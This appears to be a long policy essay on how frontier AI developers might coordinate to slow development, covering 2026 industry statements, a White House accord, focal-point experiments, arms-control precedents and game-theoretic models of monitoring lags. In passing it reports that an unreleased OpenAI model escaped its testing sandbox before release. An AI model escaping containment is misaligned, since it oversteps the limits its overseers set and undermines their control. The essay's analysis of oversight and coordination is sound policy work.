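In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and noted that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This modest aim was probably achievable, since the signatures showed people at each leading company that some of their colleagues elsewhere were not content with the race.

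Before its rivals' chief executives spoke, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing, Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. By 11 September, Altman had spoken at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. He also told Fortune that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

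Some preparation therefore preceded the next day's endorsements. According to Berkowitz, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. on 12 September, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was right but that "the details need working through".

The four company heads spoke in public on the same day, which was close in form to the best case in Cooper and colleagues' experiment. But the students in that experiment had announced their own next move, while the company heads mostly said what the industry ought to do.

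| Statement by one of two developers | With prisoner's dilemma payoffs | With stag hunt payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone should have to pace | Sincere, since a binding rule brings 10 instead of 5 | Sincere, for the same reason |
| We will pace if our rival does | Would break it, since racing then brings 12 | Would keep it, since racing then brings only 8 |
| We will pace whatever our rival does | Loses 5 if the rival races and 2 if it paces | Loses 5 if the rival races and gains 2 if it paces |

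A developer's rivals need to know what it would do if they slowed down without a rule. They can't learn that from a call for joint rules or from Hassabis's answer at Davos.

Amodei's essay contained one promise that Anthropic could keep by itself, to give outside evaluators employee-like access. ABC News reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. This was the clearest case that day of one company's statement leading another to make a specific promise, and the measure requires a company to give up far less than slowing down would.

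Late that night, David Sacks posted a dare to pace without waiting for the government, which called for the statement in the table's last row. Eleven days later, Altman came closer to making that statement when he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. He also told the council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Rivals can check whether a promise to slow down has been kept only if it includes a speed or a date.

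### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. In two pages, they agreed that companies training frontier models should have

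- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking other systems,
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they accepted no limit on speed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies already had several of the practices in place.

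Nvidia chief Huang signed the accord, though earlier that month Huang had advised running as fast as possible. After signing, Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and described the developers as "moving together as one". Nvidia sells chips to the others, so its position differs from theirs. But if someone who opposes slowing down can sign comfortably, a signature doesn't show whether a developer would slow down.

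The accord may still be worth having. Zuckerberg called it a start. Outside auditors could make later promises about speed easier to check, and the companies could make those promises at their regular meetings. Most of the accord also resembles the part of Responsible Care that seems to have worked, since a company whose model breaks into someone else's computers itself faces lawsuits and embarrassment.

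### What the companies did next

Anthropic's development sped up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data between mid-August and late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic broke no promise, because it had not committed to a pace. It had also given METR access to the data, which a developer that only wanted to appear cautious would have had good reason to refuse.

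In November, three of the companies whose leaders had endorsed pacing released new models. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. To a rival watching from outside, these releases looked just like a race, though they don't prove that the September statements were insincere. Pacing in Amodei's sense doesn't mean a halt, and a model released in November partly reflects decisions made months before.

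The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei reported in November, and OpenAI has introduced what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded" ones. Both companies have also delayed training. The most visible step towards restraint by Google, Meta and xAI has been signing the accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI both made new statements on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want companies to demonstrate safeguards that match their models' abilities, under shared standards that keep cautious companies from falling behind. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) points out, they didn't explain how anyone would enforce this. This is again a call for joint rules, which a developer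 with either set of payoffs could make in good faith.

Anthropic's statement included a more concrete step, a delay in pre-training its next model until January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

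Observers disagree about how much to infer from the delay. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much more caution than Anthropic has shown, thinks the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts its interests (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether outsiders could tell the delay from "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pre-training and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages anyway. Another reader replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably bring out a whistleblower. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of the normal cycle.

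That third reader, RogerDearnaley, thinks it makes sense for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down, itself included, while refusing to stop alone. If Anthropic put the chance of a good outcome at 80 per cent with itself in the lead and 60 per cent with another developer there, stopping alone would be a bad bet. A developer in a stag hunt would behave this way, but one in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same things.

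The earlier calculation gives a rival a rough standard for judging the delay. Suppose the rival had put the chance that Anthropic would pace at 60 per cent. The news should then be enough to make the rival pace only if a company that meant to race would have been at most 60 per cent as likely to make the same announcement as one that meant to pace. This relative likelihood could be well below 60 per cent if Anthropic actually left computers idle or gave up part of its lead. It would be close to 100 per cent if Anthropic had just finished a training run, because a racing company could then have made the announcement without giving anything up.

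## Limits that everyone can recognise

Developers that want to pace their work together have to follow the same limit. The company heads who endorsed Amodei's September essay agreed on a direction, but one could have acted on it by capping the size of training runs and another by delaying releases. The first would have seen its rival still training ever larger models.

Suppose that in the running example a developer gets 0 if it and its rival keep different limits, as if it had paced alone, and still gets 8 if it races against a rival that keeps any limit. Under this harsh assumption, even a developer that is certain its rival will keep some limit will race unless it is at least 80 per cent sure that they will keep the same one, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. If two limits seem equally likely, both developers race, although both want to pace.

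A focal point is an option that players expect one another to choose because it stands out. It can determine which limit developers keep, but it has much less effect on whether they keep one at all. Even when there is only one limit to choose, a developer still races if it isn't confident enough that its rival will keep to that limit.

### Why some options stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate first. A common answer was noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017).

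Schelling thought that the same process could limit conflicts. Two advancing armies might both stop at a river because each commander expects the other to think of it. The river may leave one side with worse land, but that side accepts it because there is no other line where both expect to stop. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews how well laboratory experiments support this idea.

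Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran the classic test in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They asked some students simply to name a year, a flower and so on, and paid others if they gave the same answer as an unknown partner.

| Question | Most common answer when just picking | Most common answer when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| A flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |
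| A boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
| A number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |

When asked for a year, 61 per cent of players chose 1990, the year of the experiment, so two players drawn at random would match at least 37 per cent of the time. For numbers, 40 per cent chose 1, which guarantees a match rate of only 16 per cent.

There are two main explanations of how people do this. One, level-k reasoning, assumes that some people pick whatever comes to mind, others choose the best reply to those people, and others choose the best reply to that second group. This explains the rose well, because it was already the most common choice among people who were just picking. It explains 1990 less well, because people who were just picking often gave their own year of birth.

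In team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, each player asks what "we" should do. In *A Theory of Focal Points* (Sugden, 1995), players may describe the same options to themselves differently, so they look for a rule that would work well if everyone followed it. "Choose the current year" gives both players the same answer, while "choose your year of birth" usually doesn't. A limit that a company defines in its own internal terms is likewise a poor candidate for a joint limit.

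Numbers are generally a weak basis for matching. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, tested 100 students on 16 categories. When students could name anything in the category, the chance of a match was 85 per cent for sports and 18 per cent for positive numbers, the lowest of any category. Offering only five numbers raised the chance of a match to 27 per cent, and the most popular choice changed from 1 to 10.

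Several well-known options can also make it harder to coordinate on one. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) reports an experiment in which 64 per cent of players chose the Chinese city Tianjin when the alternatives were two obscure American presidents. Only 22 per cent chose it when the alternatives were Lincoln and Washington, and the rest split between the two presidents. Yet 80 per cent of another group identified Tianjin when asked to pick the odd one out. Companies might likewise fail to settle on an unusually clear limit for AI if several of them had already made their own proposals famous.

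### When a limit hurts one developer more

In all these games, players don't care which answer they match on. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich had pairs choose between options labelled X and Y, then changed the payoffs so that each option paid a different player slightly more.

| Payoffs to the two players if they match | Players choosing X | Chance of a match |
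|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents made players match less often than if they had tossed coins. Level-k reasoning may explain this. Suppose each player thinks there is a 52 per cent chance that the other will insist on the option that pays the other more. If a player's better option pays $5.10 and the worse one pays $5, giving way earns an average of 0.52 × $5, or $2.60, and insisting earns 0.48 × $5.10, or $2.45. Both players therefore give way and fail to match. If the better option pays $6, insisting earns an average of $2.88, so both insist and again fail to match. The players behaved roughly this way, tending to avoid their own better option at $5.10 and to choose it at $6 and $10.

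Larger stakes don't seem to help when payoffs are unequal. In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that people chose the obvious label more often as stakes rose, but only when the payoffs were equal.

AI developers would usually prefer one limit to another. A cap on training computation would most hurt the company with the most computers, while a restriction on AI-run research would most hurt the company whose models do the most research. Each company would probably favour the limit that hurts it least, and on this evidence even an obvious label wouldn't get them to choose the same limit without discussion.

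Disagreement over which option to choose hinders coordination more than inequality itself does. In *The Pizza Night Game* (2020), Isoni, Sugden and Zheng tested a game where one player earned more than the other whichever option they matched on. Players still used labels successfully. A company that expected to lose most under every plausible limit would therefore be less of an obstacle than two companies that favoured different limits, provided it still preferred accepting a limit to racing.

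How players see the problem also matters. In an earlier experiment that Isoni and colleagues review, two players claimed discs on a table, and neither earned anything if both claimed the same one. Most players claimed the disc nearer to them. Nearness raised earnings from 49 to 65 per cent of the available total when the two discs were worth 6 and 5, but only from 35 to 37 per cent when they were worth 10 and 1.

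Developers might find it easier to agree when they don't know whom an agreement would favour. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that they should settle how their systems will bargain while this is still unknown. The laboratory evidence is discouraging. Players in the disc game who didn't know which disc was worth more to whom relied on nearness less than players whose interests plainly coincided.

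Developers can also talk to each other, and whoever speaks first has an advantage. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which two players preferred different equilibria. The pair reached the first player's preferred equilibrium 19 per cent of the time without messages and 96 per cent of the time when that player could announce a choice. A company that publicly announces a limit may therefore get others to adopt it, but it has good reason to choose a limit that suits itself. A government or standards body could make the announcement instead, at almost no cost.

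Labels matter less when negotiations are longer. When players had 90 seconds to exchange claims in the disc game, they tried first to claim all the available money and then to share it evenly. Nearness mainly affected who got the larger share when an even split was impossible. But people can disagree about what counts as even. Equal computing power, equal percentage cuts and equal delays would be three quite different agreements for companies of different sizes.

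### Gas and nuclear weapons

Schelling's best-known examples of recognisable limits come from war. Britain, Germany and the United States held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, but none of them used it in battle against the others. Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a rule allowing some gas would have raised questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. The two sides could arrive at "no gas" without negotiating because it left none of these questions to settle.

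The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of gas in war, although the United States hadn't ratified it and many members reserved the right to retaliate. Fear of retaliation probably deterred armies more than the ban did. Japan used gas against Chinese forces, which couldn't reply in kind, and Germany murdered vast numbers of defenceless people with gas in its camps. Another explanation, from Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), is that gas didn't suit the way these armies planned to fight. If so, the limit held partly because few commanders wanted to use gas.

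The line against using nuclear weapons has held since 1945, even in wars that nuclear powers lost or fought to a stalemate. Destructive power doesn't explain where the line is, since the smallest American warheads of the 1960s were about as powerful as the largest conventional bombs. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling argued in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was a convention that had grown stronger with each decade of non-use.

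The taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks. Press, Sagan and Valentino found in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) that many Americans would support a nuclear strike in a hypothetical conflict if it worked better than a conventional one. Fear of retaliation also discourages nuclear use. A focal line lets each side know what would count as a breach, but their reason to avoid one comes from the payoffs.

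Both limits are complete bans, and the victim of a breach would normally know about it at once. Most proposals for AI instead set a maximum amount, and a rival may not notice for months that a developer has exceeded it.

### The naval ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer precedent because it set numerical limits. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing that the great naval powers stop building battleships immediately and fix their fleets in proportion to their existing strength. The treaty limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy.

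Existing strength was a natural focal point, but it didn't settle the figure alone. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its delegates and knew that it would accept 60. Japan accepted that figure in return for a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands.

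The battleship limits largely held for 14 years, a long time for an arms agreement. Battleships were hard to hide and took years to build. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead. Designers built cruisers right up to the size and gun limits, and some Japanese and Italian ships exceeded them.

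A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers. By then many Japanese officers regarded Japan's lower ratio as a humiliation. It demanded equality, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

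The treaty's collapse had much larger causes than naval design, including Japan's expansion in China. Still, the treaty gives reason to expect that developers under a numerical limit will shift their efforts to whatever the limit leaves out, and that those who accepted a smaller share will seek new terms once they feel stronger.

### Candidate limits for AI

The table compares four limits that governments or companies have adopted or proposed.

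| Limit | Does it stand out? | Can outsiders measure it? | Who loses most? | How could a developer get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold for training computation | Yes, the figures are round and already in law | Fairly well, from chips and running time | The company with the most computers | Train more efficiently or copy a stronger model |
| A ban on handing AI research to AI | As a slogan, but not in practice | Poorly, without internal records | The company whose models do the most research | Keep a person nominally in charge |
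| Capability levels in company frameworks | Not jointly, because each company has its own | Partly, through disputed tests | Whoever reaches the level first | Choose easier tests or rewrite the level |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model does AI research | Fairly well, though the number is arbitrary | The days are easy to count, but the model's use is not | The company that is improving fastest | Bring in new models in small steps |

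**Training computation.** The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's duties for developers of such models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. New York has adopted a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

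These laws require disclosures and safety measures from developers that cross a threshold, but none of them stops developers from crossing it. A joint limit could use the same number, but the laws would not give developers a reason to stay below it.

The thresholds also go out of date quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 would take less than a twentieth as many three years later. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, but outperformed the original GPT-4, which had taken several times as many. The thresholds also leave out the computation that a finished model uses to reason for longer about a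 problem.

Lawmakers can lower a threshold as training becomes more efficient, and the AI Act lets the Commission do so. But each change would reopen the argument about who bears the burden, and a threshold that changes every year is harder for everyone to anticipate.

**AI research by AI.** "No AI builds its successor" is a less clear limit than "no gas" because, as Amodei points out, recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation, is a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine work such as writing code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. Companies have already crossed the clear line of "none", and there is no obvious place to stop before the other end.

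**Capability levels.** Limits based on capability levels come closest to measuring the danger, and they don't weaken as training becomes more efficient. But companies define and test these levels differently, so there are several prominent options and no common standard. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that, given the present state of risk assessment, a government can't block a model for being too risky without making contested judgements. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, which, like battleship tonnage, is easier to count.

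Because no clear line exists, Amodei proposes a speed limit in the form of a waiting period. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule is simple to state and the same for every company. It would cost companies less than a pause because they could keep selling their models.

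A waiting period would gain much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement from January 2027.

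These forecasts depend on a speculative model of how AI speeds up its own development, but the gap between two months and a year or more is large. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14 days to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland views the experiment more favourably, seeing value in practising the technique and estimating a delay of two to four weeks if Anthropic kept it up.

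Developers could design around the wording of the rule, as happened with the cruiser limits. If only a "significantly" stronger model triggers the wait, a developer could introduce a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last. If the wait starts when training ends, the developer could use an unfinished version for research before then. Applying the wait to every improvement would close the first gap, but inspectors would then have to monitor the company's internal use of its models almost continuously.

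The choice of 60 days is a further weakness, because nothing about AI development makes it a more natural wait than 45 or 120. It would become a focal point only because someone prominent had proposed it. Other figures already compete with it, and Anthropic, a leading company, has put one of them, 14 days, into practice. A rival that wanted to do as little as possible could adopt 14 days instead of Amodei's 60 and still appear to be following Anthropic's lead.

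## Seeing sooner what rivals are doing

A limit restrains a developer only if its rivals would notice a breach in time to respond. Navies could count one another's battleships in the shipyards, but an AI company can train a model for months before anyone outside knows about it. The detection lag is the time between when a developer speeds up or slows down and when its rivals learn of it.

In the running example, a developer gets 10 if it and its rival both pace, and 8 if it races while the rival paces. The 8 depends partly on how soon the rival finds out. The longer the rival keeps pacing without knowing, the bigger the developer's lead and the higher its payoff from racing. If the delay is long enough to push that payoff above 10, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

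### How long a lag pacing can survive

The results from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* described so far assume that firms see one another's speed immediately. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm develop models in private. A model becomes public, earns profits and creates danger only after a fixed lag, L. Both firms start by pacing, and either will race permanently once it sees that the other has stopped pacing.

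A firm that secretly starts racing faces a pacing rival until the rival finds out and responds, after a lag L. By then the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for the rest of the race. In the middle range of risk, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, pacing remains an equilibrium only if the lag is at most L*, the lag at which the value of cheating, B(L*), equals the value of pacing, P(0). Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

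This result needs a ceiling on the hazard, below the upper cutoff of (1 − g)α. The earlier example with a steadily rising hazard has no ceiling, so suppose instead that the hazard is 0.9 anywhere above the safety threshold. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3 as before, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the value of cheating is

B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L).

Pacing is worth 0.4, while cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival responds at once and 0.417 if it never does. Cheating is therefore worth more than pacing only if the rival takes longer than L* ≈ 0.61 to respond. A developer that hides its cheating for that long gains a lead of 0.30, which keeps its profits 36 per cent higher than in an even race.

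If profits grow 30 percentage points a year faster when firms race together than when they pace together, as assumed earlier, one unit of time is 20 months.

| Hazard above safety | Chance of ruin in a year of racing | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | None |
| 0.6 | 30% | 1.8 months |
| 0.7 | 34% | 3.9 months |
| 0.8 | 38% | 7.0 months |
| 0.9 | 42% | 12.2 months |

The dangers are enormous because the firms count only their own profits and, with a discount rate of 3, are very impatient. The lags are therefore only illustrative, but their pattern is informative. Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats then gains less from its lead. They can tolerate only a shorter lag when development is faster. If profits, danger and safety research all moved twice as fast, and firms discounted the future twice as heavily,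 every lag in the table would halve.

The extension leaves out the harm a hidden model can do before its developer deploys it. An AI company can use an unreleased model for research, and OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox before release.

### Stopping first and stopping together

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops racing can never start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news arrives at rate ω, the average delay is 1/ω. A firm that has heard nothing therefore can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

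The firm that stops first takes a risk. Its technology stops improving while its rival's progress reduces its profits, and the danger continues until the rival learns of the stop and stops too. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the discount rate r is 0.1 and the hazard λ is 1. Profits grow at rate α = 0.5 with a firm's own progress and shrink at rate β = 0.25 with its rival's. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever 1.18, and stopping alone while the rival never stops 0.74.

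Against a rival that races until it hears of a stop, stopping first is better than racing for ever if the news rate exceeds

rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

The news could therefore take an average of 15 units of time to reach the rival, even though a race ends in disaster after an average of one. The first firm to stop would then have only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival hears before disaster. Stopping is still worthwhile because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. Firms need faster news if their own progress is more profitable or if they are less patient, and they can manage with slower news if the technology is more dangerous.

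When firms learn what their rivals are doing more slowly than the threshold rate, a joint stop and an endless race are both equilibria. When they learn faster than that, every equilibrium ends in a stop. The firms may still race for a while first, because each would rather stop second and benefit from its rival's restraint during the lag. Once monitoring is fast, the upper limit on this expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

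### When faster news does harm

Each firm in that example is sure that its rival would respond sensibly to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that either firm could be a "crazy type" that never stops, and they measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational. At odds of 0.09, a firm believes there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

The table uses those odds and the same payoffs. The first two choices assume that rational firms have agreed to stop on a specific date. The other two assume that a rational rival will race until it hears of a stop.

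| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first, with no agreement | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

With an average lag of 3.3, a firm does best to stop on the agreed date. If it kept racing while it waited for proof, and its rival was rational and had already stopped, the firm would probably cause the disaster before the proof arrived.

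At an average lag of 1, proof comes quickly enough that each firm waits for the other to stop first. Neither stops, so racing forever is the only equilibrium. At an average lag of 0.33, a firm gains by stopping first even without an agreement, because a rational rival will soon follow.

As monitoring improves, the joint stop breaks down once the news rate rises above about 0.43, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only above about 1.79. Between those rates, neither way of cooperating works.

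For a given speed of news, Fudenberg and Koh divide trust, measured as odds, into three zones. With low trust, firms race for ever in every equilibrium. With medium trust, a joint stop and an endless race are both equilibria. With high trust, stopping first can be worthwhile, and the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race for ever is inversely proportional to the square of the odds. With an average news lag of 0.33, that limit is 66 per cent at odds of 0.09 and about 0.5 per cent at even odds. Instant news would lower the 66 per cent only to 30 per cent, so in this example more trust helps much more than faster news.

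In this example, faster news does harm only if each firm thinks there is between about a 7 and 12 per cent chance that its rival is rational. The range is so low because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. With a hazard of 0.6, a discount rate of 0.3, and α and β unchanged, the same formulas give a range of 57 to 70 per cent, which is a more plausible level of trust between business rivals.

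The harm also depends on stops being permanent. A firm that stops permanently cannot respond if its rival keeps going, so it has a strong reason to demand proof before stopping. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can speed up again as soon as it sees that its rival is still racing, so it loses less by slowing down first.

Permanent stops also have an advantage. A firm that sees its rival stop for good prefers to stop as well, so learning quickly of a rival's stop can rule out endless racing. When firms can restart, racing remains an equilibrium even if each sees the other's every move, because each may expect the other's pause to end. Fudenberg and Koh add that the threat of restarting can prolong a race or support an earlier stop, depending on which equilibrium the firms are in.

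Most proposed measures are closer to the reversible case, because an AI company that delays training can resume whenever it likes. The harm from faster news about rivals matters more for steps that are hard to undo, such as giving up chips. Faster news makes an ordinary pause easier to sustain, but developers still need some other reason to start one.

### Reaction times in the laboratory

Experiments support the claim that faster responses help cooperation. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. When they could change their choice at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent in most versions of the game. The rate was less than half that when they could change their choice only eight times, and close to zero when they could choose only once. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the wait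 between choices got shorter.

Noisy information damages cooperation less than theory might suggest. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared players who saw each other's past choices accurately with players who received unreliable signals. Both groups sustained cooperation, but those with unreliable signals were more lenient and didn't retaliate at the first bad sign. Among AI developers, leniency would prevent a false report from starting a race, but it would also give a real cheat more time, as would a longer lag in detecting the cheating.

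Cooperation also depends on how many other players each player can see. In *Perfect and Imperfect Real-Time Monitoring in a Minimum-Effort Game* (2012), Deck and Nikiforakis used a game in which everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort in the group. When players could watch everyone else's choices as they made them, almost all groups reached the best equilibrium. When players could watch only their two neighbours in a circle, groups did no better than those in which nobody could watch anyone. A player who saw both neighbours working hard still didn't know what those neighbours could see.

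Strangers can cooperate if they know something about each other's past behaviour. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) reviews experiments in which people saw three to six of a new partner's past actions, and reports that cooperation rates were usually 50 to 75 per cent. People generally cooperated more when they saw more actions. According to the paper's theory, such records sustain cooperation only in some prisoner's dilemmas, but it identifies only one experiment with payoffs that could test this.

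### Inspections that reveal too much

States seldom let rivals inspect them, even though rivals have much to gain from seeing one another's conduct. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could use what it learns to win a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

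A small example shows how the first requirement works in their model. Suppose a secret weapons effort costs a state 0.2 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and success is worth 10 more to the state than being caught. The expected gain is 0.8. The state loses a deal worth 2 if the effort succeeds, because new weapons can't stay secret, or if it fails and inspectors detect it. To deter the state, the chance of losing the deal has to be at least 40 per cent, so inspectors need at least a one in three chance of detecting a failed effort. There is no deal if inspections that thorough would also show the other side where to bomb.

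Without the second requirement, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting cheating was, because a state could allow more inspections. Coe and Vaynman therefore think that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare.

They find the conflict between the two requirements in three quite different settings.

- Iraq suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. It believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003.
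- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them as a check on Germany. The naval treaties did better because spies could check the building of large warships.
- During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The two sides accepted inspections only when these gave away little else.

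These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending was caused by the conflict over inspections. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can also cite spying as a respectable excuse, and earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, AI is hard to inspect. Inspections have to be more intrusive when the restricted activity looks like a permitted one, and the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Inspections are also riskier when other secrets are kept in the same place. A competitor that saw the records needed to judge how fast a laboratory is improving its models would also learn how to make those improvements.

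### What outsiders can see of AI companies

Data centres are the easiest part of a rival's work to observe. Epoch AI tracks the construction of the largest ones through satellite images and permits. The images give a fair idea of how much computing power a company will have, but they don't show how the company uses it.

Developers learn a little more about their rivals from reporting rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the 10²⁵ threshold for training compute. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing a systemic risk, but not the details of their training. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Neither rule lets rivals track how fast a company is progressing.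 Companies guard that information closely, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes computing and training information as commercially sensitive.

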